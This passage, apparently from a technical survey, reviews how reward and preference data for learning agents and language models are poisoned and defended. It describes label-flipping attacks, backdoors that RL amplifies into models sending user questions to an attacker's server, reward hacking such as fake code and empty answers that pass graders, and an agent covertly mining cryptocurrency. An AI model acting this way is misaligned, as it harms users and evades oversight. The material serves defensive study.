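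An authentication code stops consistent falsification on the link as effectively as any other kind of falsification there, but it doesn't protect against rewards that are already false when the source computes the code. If someone spoofs the GPS signal to an autonomous vehicle, the receiver calculates the wrong distance and then attaches a valid code to it. A dishonest rater can likewise sign a false rating with a valid key.

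In *Dynamic Watermarking*, Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016) make the same point about industrial control systems, where securing the network does not secure the sensors and machines attached to it. They cite a former employee of an Australian sewage company who issued commands that caused a series of faults. Cryptographic keys normally distinguish honest parties from outsiders, but at the physical level anyone with authorised access is a potential attacker.

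Authentication can still make other defences work better. If every sensor has its own key, an attacker who compromises one can't alter the reports of the rest. This makes it more reasonable to assume that most sources are honest, as a majority vote requires.

### Watermarking

Control engineers can test a sensor they don't trust by adding small secret random changes to the commands and checking that the readings show the effects. This method, called watermarking, developed partly in response to replay attacks, in which the attacker records normal readings and plays them back while the real system does something else. The Stuxnet worm did this at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, where it played 21 seconds of recorded readings in a loop as the centrifuges broke apart. Watermarking can reveal a replay because the recorded readings don't show the effects of the new changes. Rani and Franceschetti,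 in their 2026 work on man-in-the-middle attacks, also list it as a defence against an attacker who knows the system completely and can fabricate readings with exactly the right statistics.

Satchidanandan and Kumar explain the theory with a machine whose output x changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t + w_{t+1},$$

where u is the command and w a random disturbance. The controller knows a, b and the variance of w, but has to rely on a sensor that reports z instead of x. Without a watermark, a dishonest sensor that knows the control rule can predict every command. It can then report the output of an imaginary machine, with disturbances it has made up, and the controller will find nothing wrong.

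The controller therefore adds a secret random number e to each command. At every step it calculates what the disturbance must have been if the sensor is honest:

$$n_{t+1} = z_{t+1} - a\,z_t - b\,u_t.$$

It tests first whether the average of n² equals the variance of w, and second whether n is uncorrelated with the watermark e. (Satchidanandan and Kumar state the second test as an equivalent condition on another variance.) The quantity n equals w + v, where v is the distortion that the sensor adds. Even a sensor that measures the true output can compute only the sum be + w, not how much of it is watermark. If it tries to cancel part of the disturbance, it also cancels part of the watermark and fails the second test. If it adds something unrelated to the disturbance, the average of n² increases and it fails the first. In the long run, a sensor can pass both tests only if the average of v²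 is zero.

The guarantee is strong, but it depends on the controller knowing a, b and the variance of w from the start. Suppose the sensor always reports twice the true output. Doubling every term in the equation gives

$$2x_{t+1} = a\,(2x_t) + 2b\,u_t + 2w_{t+1},$$

which describes an ordinary machine that responds twice as strongly to commands and has disturbances twice as large. A controller that knows the true b will detect the discrepancy. But if the controller learned both b and the variance of w from this sensor's reports, it will have 2b for the first and four times the true value for the second, and the sensor will pass both tests.

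A learning agent is in that position with its rewards. Its random choices of action can serve as a watermark. If the agent chooses between A and B by secret coin flips, it will catch an attacker who replays old rewards without seeing the choices, because those rewards won't depend on which action it took. But if the attacker sees each true reward and inverts those from A, the rewards still depend on the action. If A really gives a reward 80% of the time and B 40%, A will appear to give one only 20% of the time. To detect this, the agent would need to know in advance how often each action should be rewarded, which is what it is trying to learn.

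Engineers can replace the equations with a learned model, but the model needs clean training data. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) study a simulated robot arm that steers by camera images while working near a moving human arm. They add a watermark to the robot's commands. A neural network predicts how the images should change after each command, and a version of CUSUM accumulates the prediction errors. Under a replay attack, the average error stays about the same but the errors vary more, because the images reflect an old watermark instead of the current one. The researchers set the normal level of error from runs without an attack, and they assume that the attacker can't observe the watermark. When signs of an attack persist, the robot stops itself using velocity measurements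 that don't come from the camera.

### Testing the trained agent

A defender can also ignore the rewards and measure what the trained agent achieves. The race results would have exposed the boat that circled in a lagoon. An engineer could check where the vehicle with the spoofed GPS signal actually stops.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows how large the difference can be. A small language model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the program that rewarded it checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the program accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted answers during training and used the results to correct the updates, the model answered 95.2% of the test questions correctly.

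An outcome test can miss faults in anything it doesn't measure. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares flawed graders with an exact one that runs alongside them. One flawed grader checks only whether a text reaches the right decision and ignores the reasons it cites. When two texts differed in true quality, that grader ranked the worse one higher 50.4% of the time, which is no better than chance.

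Comparing the rewards the agent actually earns with those in its training record also misses some attacks. When the attacker inverts A's rewards and leaves B's unchanged, the trained agent chooses B, and an independent measurement confirms the recorded reward of 0.4 per round. Any attack that only lowers the rewards of the alternatives will pass this test, including the attack by Rangi and colleagues that requires little tampering. The test would catch an attacker who raised the target action's reward, as in the seven-action example, where the record showed 8 but the action truly gave 3.

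If an attacker falsifies the rewards for the alternatives, the defender can detect the resulting loss only by measuring the alternatives too. About 30 independently measured tries each of A and B would usually be enough to show that A is better. In larger problems the defender can't try every policy, but can compare the agent with its predecessor, a human operator or an agent trained only on verified rewards. If one of these does clearly better, the agent has learned badly, though the defender can't tell from the comparison whether an attack was the cause.

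Test runs can miss bad behaviour that appears only in certain situations. A target policy may cover only a few states, and an agent with a hidden trigger behaves normally until it meets the cue. If the bad behaviour appears in 1% of test runs, the defender needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. No number of runs will reveal the behaviour if the cue never occurs during testing. The defender can start test runs in rare situations where a mistake would be serious, instead of waiting for the agent to reach them.

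## Human ratings, reward models and automatic graders in language-model training

Much of the theory of reward poisoning concerns agents that encounter the same few state-action pairs repeatedly. Language models also learn from rewards, but nearly every prompt and answer is new. The reward usually comes from a person's judgement or from a program used in its place.

### How language models learn from feedback

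A language model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. Developers then usually train it on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and finally on feedback about answers. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) treats the prompt as the state and the response as the action. If the exchange ends after one response, there is no next state to plan for, so the task is like a bandit problem with an enormous number of arms for every prompt.

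In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives every response a score. In the standard method, if one response scores d points higher than another, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer it with probability 1/(1 + e^−d). A 1-point difference gives a probability of 73%, and a 2-point difference gives 88%. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

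For mathematics and programming, developers often use an automatic grader, which compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the model's program on test cases. In a common method, the model writes several responses to each prompt and learns from how each response's reward differs from the group average. If all the responses get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

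### A grader is a fixed function

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader as a function V(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a reward. A deterministic grader always returns the same reward for the same prompt and response unless somebody changes it. Any falsification built into it is therefore consistent in Huang and Zhu's strict sense, whether it comes from an attacker or a programming mistake. Once trained, a reward model is also a fixed function until developers retrain it. If a language model acts as judge and chooses its words partly at random, its scores for the same prompt and response can vary, but they all come from one distribution.

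Scoring the same answer many times therefore reveals nothing, and the scores would pass the homogeneity test.

A reward model can make irregular falsification consistent. Suppose honest raters always reject answers that advertise a certain product, and a malicious group flips 60% of those labels. The labels now conflict, which a defender might notice. But a reward model that fits them scores the advertising answer about 0.4 higher, which corresponds to a 60% preference. It does so every time, so the language model's rewards no longer show any conflict.

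### Comparing similar answers

If a response has 100 words and the model has two plausible choices for each, there are about 10³⁰ possible responses. Long answers to the same prompt rarely repeat exactly, so a defender has little data for tests that need many observations of one state-action pair. The defender has to compare the rewards of similar pairs instead, as Mancuso and colleagues did on their grid, and must make assumptions about which pairs deserve similar rewards.

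Some of these assumptions are safe in mathematics. Since 1/2 equals 0.5, a grader that accepts only one of them is wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit that rewrote correct answers in mathematically identical forms. Four configurations of widely used graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. In another study cited in the survey, researchers trained a language model using a reward model that scores individual reasoning steps. When they rephrased the responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, which suggests that much of the gain came from wording.

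Nearly identical answers can deserve very different rewards, because changing one digit can make a right answer wrong. Rephrasing a recommendation also fails to expose a reward model that favours one company, because every version gets the same bonus. Swapping in a competitor's name might expose the bias, if the defender thinks of that test and has reason to believe the two recommendations are equally good.

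### Which errors do the most damage

Training a language model on one prompt also affects its answers to others. False rewards do the most damage when they follow a pattern the model can learn and reproduce.

Egashira and colleagues trained small models on sums with decimal numbers, introducing different kinds of error into an otherwise correct grader. When the grader made moderate numbers of random errors, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate. The result was similar when it rejected correct answers in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid that format. Accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the grader accepted any answer close enough to the right one, it was accepting nearly every response by about step 50. This left the models with almost nothing to learn from, and their accuracy stalled.

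Two other versions accepted any response that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of its answers but mostly still did the arithmetic. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation program code and made up the result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the correct grader. The grader's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes, so a defender can't rely on checking a sample of the untrained model's answers.

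For errors that depend only on whether an answer is right, Gupta and Joshi give a simple formula. If the grader accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, the average reward is ρ⁺ for a wrong answer and 1 − ρ⁻ for a right one. The difference between them,

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-,$$

determines how strongly training favours right answers. In one study they cite, the rewards were flipped for 40% of the questions, so J was only 0.2. The model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, against 75.85% with correct rewards. These errors were consistent for each question, but the flipped questions had no shared feature for the model to exploit. Tolerance varies between models, and another one collapsed when 30% of the questions were flipped.

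Persistent errors also occur without an attacker. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies wrong programs that pass a test suite developers already use. Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs against a language-model judge, five of which collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

### Flipped labels in a stored preference file

Some developers train with DPO on a file of comparisons that they collected earlier. Yang and colleagues worked out how much an attacker can change the result by flipping labels in that file, so that the worse response counts as the better one. They studied simple models that score each response as a weighted sum of known features. Training adjusts the weights until the pulls from all the comparisons balance, including a pull back towards the starting model. Flipping a label changes that comparison's pull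 by

$$v = \beta\,\big(\psi(\text{preferred}) - \psi(\text{rejected})\big),$$

where ψ lists a response's features, β is a training setting, and "preferred" refers to the original label. This change is the same whatever the current weights are, so the effects of several flips simply add up.

To install a target policy exactly, the attacker needs flips whose combined effect cancels g, the total pull that the honest labels would exert at that policy. Suppose no v is longer than B, and the cosine of the angle between any two is at most μ in absolute value. Yang and colleagues proved that no attack with K flips can succeed if

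$$\lVert g\rVert^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big).$$

With B = 1, 25 flips can cancel a pull of at most 5 if all their effects are at right angles to each other. The limit rises to about 12 if μ is 0.2, and to 25 if the effects can all point the same way. A file of varied comparisons is therefore harder to poison than one with many comparisons that test the same thing. The condition can rule out an attack but can't prove that one exists.

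In an experiment on 50 comparisons from a public dataset of human preferences, flipping seven labels moved the trained policy 0.224 away from the one that honest labels produced and left it about 0.012 from the attacker's target. The researchers built the target from a known set of seven flips, so a successful attack was certain to exist, and the result is only weak evidence of how easily an attacker could install an arbitrary policy. They also gave the attacker full knowledge of the features and did not test a defence.

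Adding comparisons can be a less efficient attack than flipping existing ones. Yang and colleagues cite *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) for the result that an attacker who only adds comparisons must add a number proportional to the size of the original dataset. In experiments on larger language models, Fu, Sharma and colleagues poisoned the preference data of 22 models (*PoisonBench*, 2024). The effect grew steadily with the logarithm of the poisoned share, and larger models were not always more resistant. *SAFER* (2025) cites attacks that succeeded by flipping only 0.3% of the labels.

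### Honest rewards that strengthen planted behaviour

Correct rewards can also make a model worse if someone has already tampered with it. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, added a small number of poisoned examples to a model's fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the model sent users' questions to an outside server and used the replies in at most 0.2% of responses. The researchers then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning, using unaltered questions and rewards. Because the server returned correct answers, responses that used it received higher rewards, and the model came to use the server more often.

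After training, the open model Qwen3-8B contacted the server nearly every time on the training questions and about 20% of the time on unfamiliar ones. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were about 98% and 13%. Across all the main experiments, the rates after training ranged from 40% to 98% on training questions and from 13% to 30% on unfamiliar ones. The starting tendency must be strong enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen the behaviour, and the same training did not do so when the researchers planted a smaller share of poisoned examples.

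The server's operator can also teach the model other things by adding text to the correct answers. In one experiment, the added text promoted a brand of 3D printer. Qwen's mentions of that brand on new questions rose from 7% to 68%, and it still favored the brand when it didn't contact the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertising but still learned to send out questions.

Checking the rewards would not expose this attack, because every reward is correct. The model's accuracy would look reassuring too. In one run, accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97% while the share of responses that used the server rose from 2% to 97%.

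Lai and colleagues also tried two ways of finding the behaviour in the model's responses. Llama Guard 3, a model that screens text for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 responses, but none of the 13 had contacted the server. A language model acting as an auditor flagged 22 responses, one of them correctly, for a precision of 4.5%. With so few flags, the true precision could plausibly be as high as 23%, and precision doesn't measure how many server contacts the auditor missed. Lai and colleagues think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably notice the calls. But the auditor's instructions already listed requests to outside addresses as suspicious, so telling an auditor what to look for may not be enough.

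Planted behaviour can reach developers through material they download. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) warned that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. That month, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reported that editing fewer than ten neurons could plant a hidden instruction in a capable agent, and that frontier AI agents can spot such edits in the weights. Inspecting the weights matters because tampered models behave normally in almost all conditions, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out. The same paper cites research in which safety training failed to remove planted behaviour.

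### Agreement between raters

Developers can ask several people to label the same comparison and check how often they agree. This can identify a careless or erratic rater, but a coordinated group is much harder to find. Suppose honest raters agree 70% of the time, and a malicious group labels honestly except on one topic, which makes up 1% of the comparisons. Even if the group's members contradict the honest raters every time on that topic, their overall agreement with honest raters falls only to 69.3%. Reliably telling 69.3% from 70% would take about 46,000 comparisons per rater. The group's members also agree with each other on the topic, which makes their false labels look dependable.

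Raters often disagree for innocent reasons. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) suggests that vague instructions may be part of the reason. Removing inconsistent raters can change what the model learns. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), removing them reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent raters tended to judge content more harshly. Raters can also make similar errors without coordinating, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how working conditions might bias many of them in the same direction.

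Agreement is even less useful if the attacker can get honest raters to choose the wrong item. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) studied preference data for image generators. The attacker altered images so that they looked ordinary to people, but a reward model associated them with an unrelated concept. Three people independently judged each of 120 poisoned pairs, and the majority chose the image the attacker wanted in 91.67% of cases. In a separate audit, people flagged one of the 120 as abnormal. All the labels could be honest, and relabelling the data would mostly confirm them.

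There seem to be no published measurements of how well agreement checks catch a coordinated group of raters in language-model training. Measuring agreement topic by topic, and between raters recruited separately, would be more sensitive than calculating one overall figure. If two groups disagreed, the defender would still have to decide whether the disagreement was honest or one group was lying.

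### Filtering the training data

Filters look for examples that differ from the rest. *The Alignment Illusion* tried six filters on its image preferences, some based on the images' features and others on the scores from a clean reward model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested filters on poisoned fine-tuning examples, including one that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. *TraceGuard* (2026) looks for unusual relationships between examples in multimodal training data, which combine text with other media such as images.

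| Study | Data | Poisoned examples caught | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| *The Alignment Illusion*, best of six filters | Image preferences | 23.8% | 5% |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, improbable text | Multiple-choice questions | 2.8% | at most 5% |
| *TraceGuard*, average of 19 datasets | Multimodal training data | 98.4% | 5.4% |

The last result shows that filtering can work well, but not that the same method would work on preference labels. If 200 of a defender's 10,000 pairs were poisoned, the best of the six image filters would remove about 48 of them and 490 clean pairs, leaving 152 poisoned pairs in the data.

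*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones and set its filters to flag 2% of the data. Most versions found none of the poisoned examples, and even the best missed most of them. The poisoned examples were fluent and on topic, so they didn't stand out.

False examples can be easier for a model to learn than clean ones, which undermines filters that rely on them being harder. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, after two passes through the fine-tuning data, the model made smaller errors on the poisoned examples, so the filter ranked nearly all of them as less suspicious than the clean ones. A likely reason is that the poisoned examples were consistent with one another.

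In earlier work on preference data, *RLHFPoison* (2023) tried only a basic filter of this kind and called defence a challenging research problem. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that poisoned preferences were hard to detect, but that the attack became less effective when developers used separate data to train the reward model and the language model.

### Learning methods that expect wrong labels

Other methods keep all the comparisons and allow for some false labels. Suppose a fraction ε of labels flip at random, and p is the true share of raters who prefer the first response. The observed share q is then

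$$q = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If ε is known and below one half, the learner can recover p from enough comparisons.

The correction fails if the attacker flips labels on only one topic. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the safe response on a topic that makes up 1% of the data, and the attacker flips every label on that topic, so that support for the safe response appears to be 20%. A learner who correctly assumes that 1% of all labels are false calculates p = 0.19/0.98, or about 19%, which is slightly further from the true 80% than the uncorrected figure.

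*The Alignment Illusion* makes a similar objection to robust preference learning. Most of these methods assume noise rather than carefully chosen false feedback. Limiting how strongly the reward model responds may shrink the false preference without reversing it, and reinforcement learning can then amplify what remains. The paper argues this but doesn't test it. The certified limits of Bose and colleagues also hold only if false examples arrive at random. Gupta and Joshi found the same gap in research on graders, where most remedies have been tested against only one kind of error.

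### Several reward models or judges

A defender can look for responses on which several reward models disagree. But if the models were all trained on the same poisoned comparisons, they may share the same false preference. Training each model on labels from a separate group of raters would give a better comparison, because an attacker in one group would not automatically affect the others.

Language models used as judges can make the same mistakes even without an attacker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are individually accurate, come from the same developer or share the same base architecture. A standard formula for n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ is

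$$\text{effective number of votes} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study that applied this formula to nine frontier models from seven families and found that together they were worth about two independent votes, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, a hundred judges would be worth only about 2.3 independent votes, so adding more judges hardly helps.

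*Judging the Judges* (2026) combined several judges in training and dropped the responses they disagreed on most. Combining the judges reduced the effect of each one's own biases but could not remove biases they shared. According to the paper, dropping these responses may discard cases where one judge detects a safety problem that the others miss.

### Expert labels and provenance

Experts can label a separate sample of comparisons through a channel the attacker can't reach. As in the earlier spot checks, 299 random checks will probably include a falsified label if 1% of the ordinary labels are falsified. Recognising that label is harder when honest labels are often wrong too. Gupta and Joshi report errors in about 20% of the labels in one well-known set of ratings for reasoning steps, and in 62% of a sample of database questions. If 20% of honest labels are wrong, a perfect expert would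 find about 60 mismatches in 299 checks, and perhaps three of them would come from the attack.

The defender then has to look for a pattern among the mismatches, such as a shared topic, rater or supplier. Provenance records make this possible by listing where each label, dataset and checkpoint came from and who has changed it. If one supplier's labels prove false, the defender can find the rest of that supplier's labels and retrain without them. A record of origin, like an authentication code, doesn't establish that the supplier was honest. Nobody appears to have measured how much provenance records reduce poisoning in language-model training, or how many expert labels developers need to defend against a realistic attack on preferences.

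### Monitoring behaviour during and after training

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises developers to log every response in full, along with the components of its reward and any notable behaviour. Developers can't rely on the total reward to detect a flaw in the grader, because the total rises when the model finds one. They can also use the logs to answer new questions about old runs.

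A change-point test may be more useful on such behaviour than on the rewards. In the experiment by Lai and colleagues, Qwen never contacted the outside server during the first 144 steps of training, but did so almost every time by step 300. A count of requests to each outside address would have shown this change without judging the answers' content. The attack also requires internet access, which developers can block during training where it is unnecessary.

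The grader needs monitoring too, because its error rate can change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. Testing it only once, before training, would have made it seem more reliable than it was on stronger models' answers.

Tests of the finished model often miss hidden behaviour even when the tester knows what to look for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) examined 13 models that other researchers had built with known hidden behaviours. Only seven passed its test, which required a model to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did.

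Lai and colleagues describe two incidents in which developers' own monitoring failed. In one, OpenAI traced odd behaviour in a released model to a reward signal that had gone unnoticed until leaked instructions drew public attention. In the other, an Alibaba agent called ROME opened a hidden network connection during reinforcement learning and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba learned of this activity from its cloud firewall.
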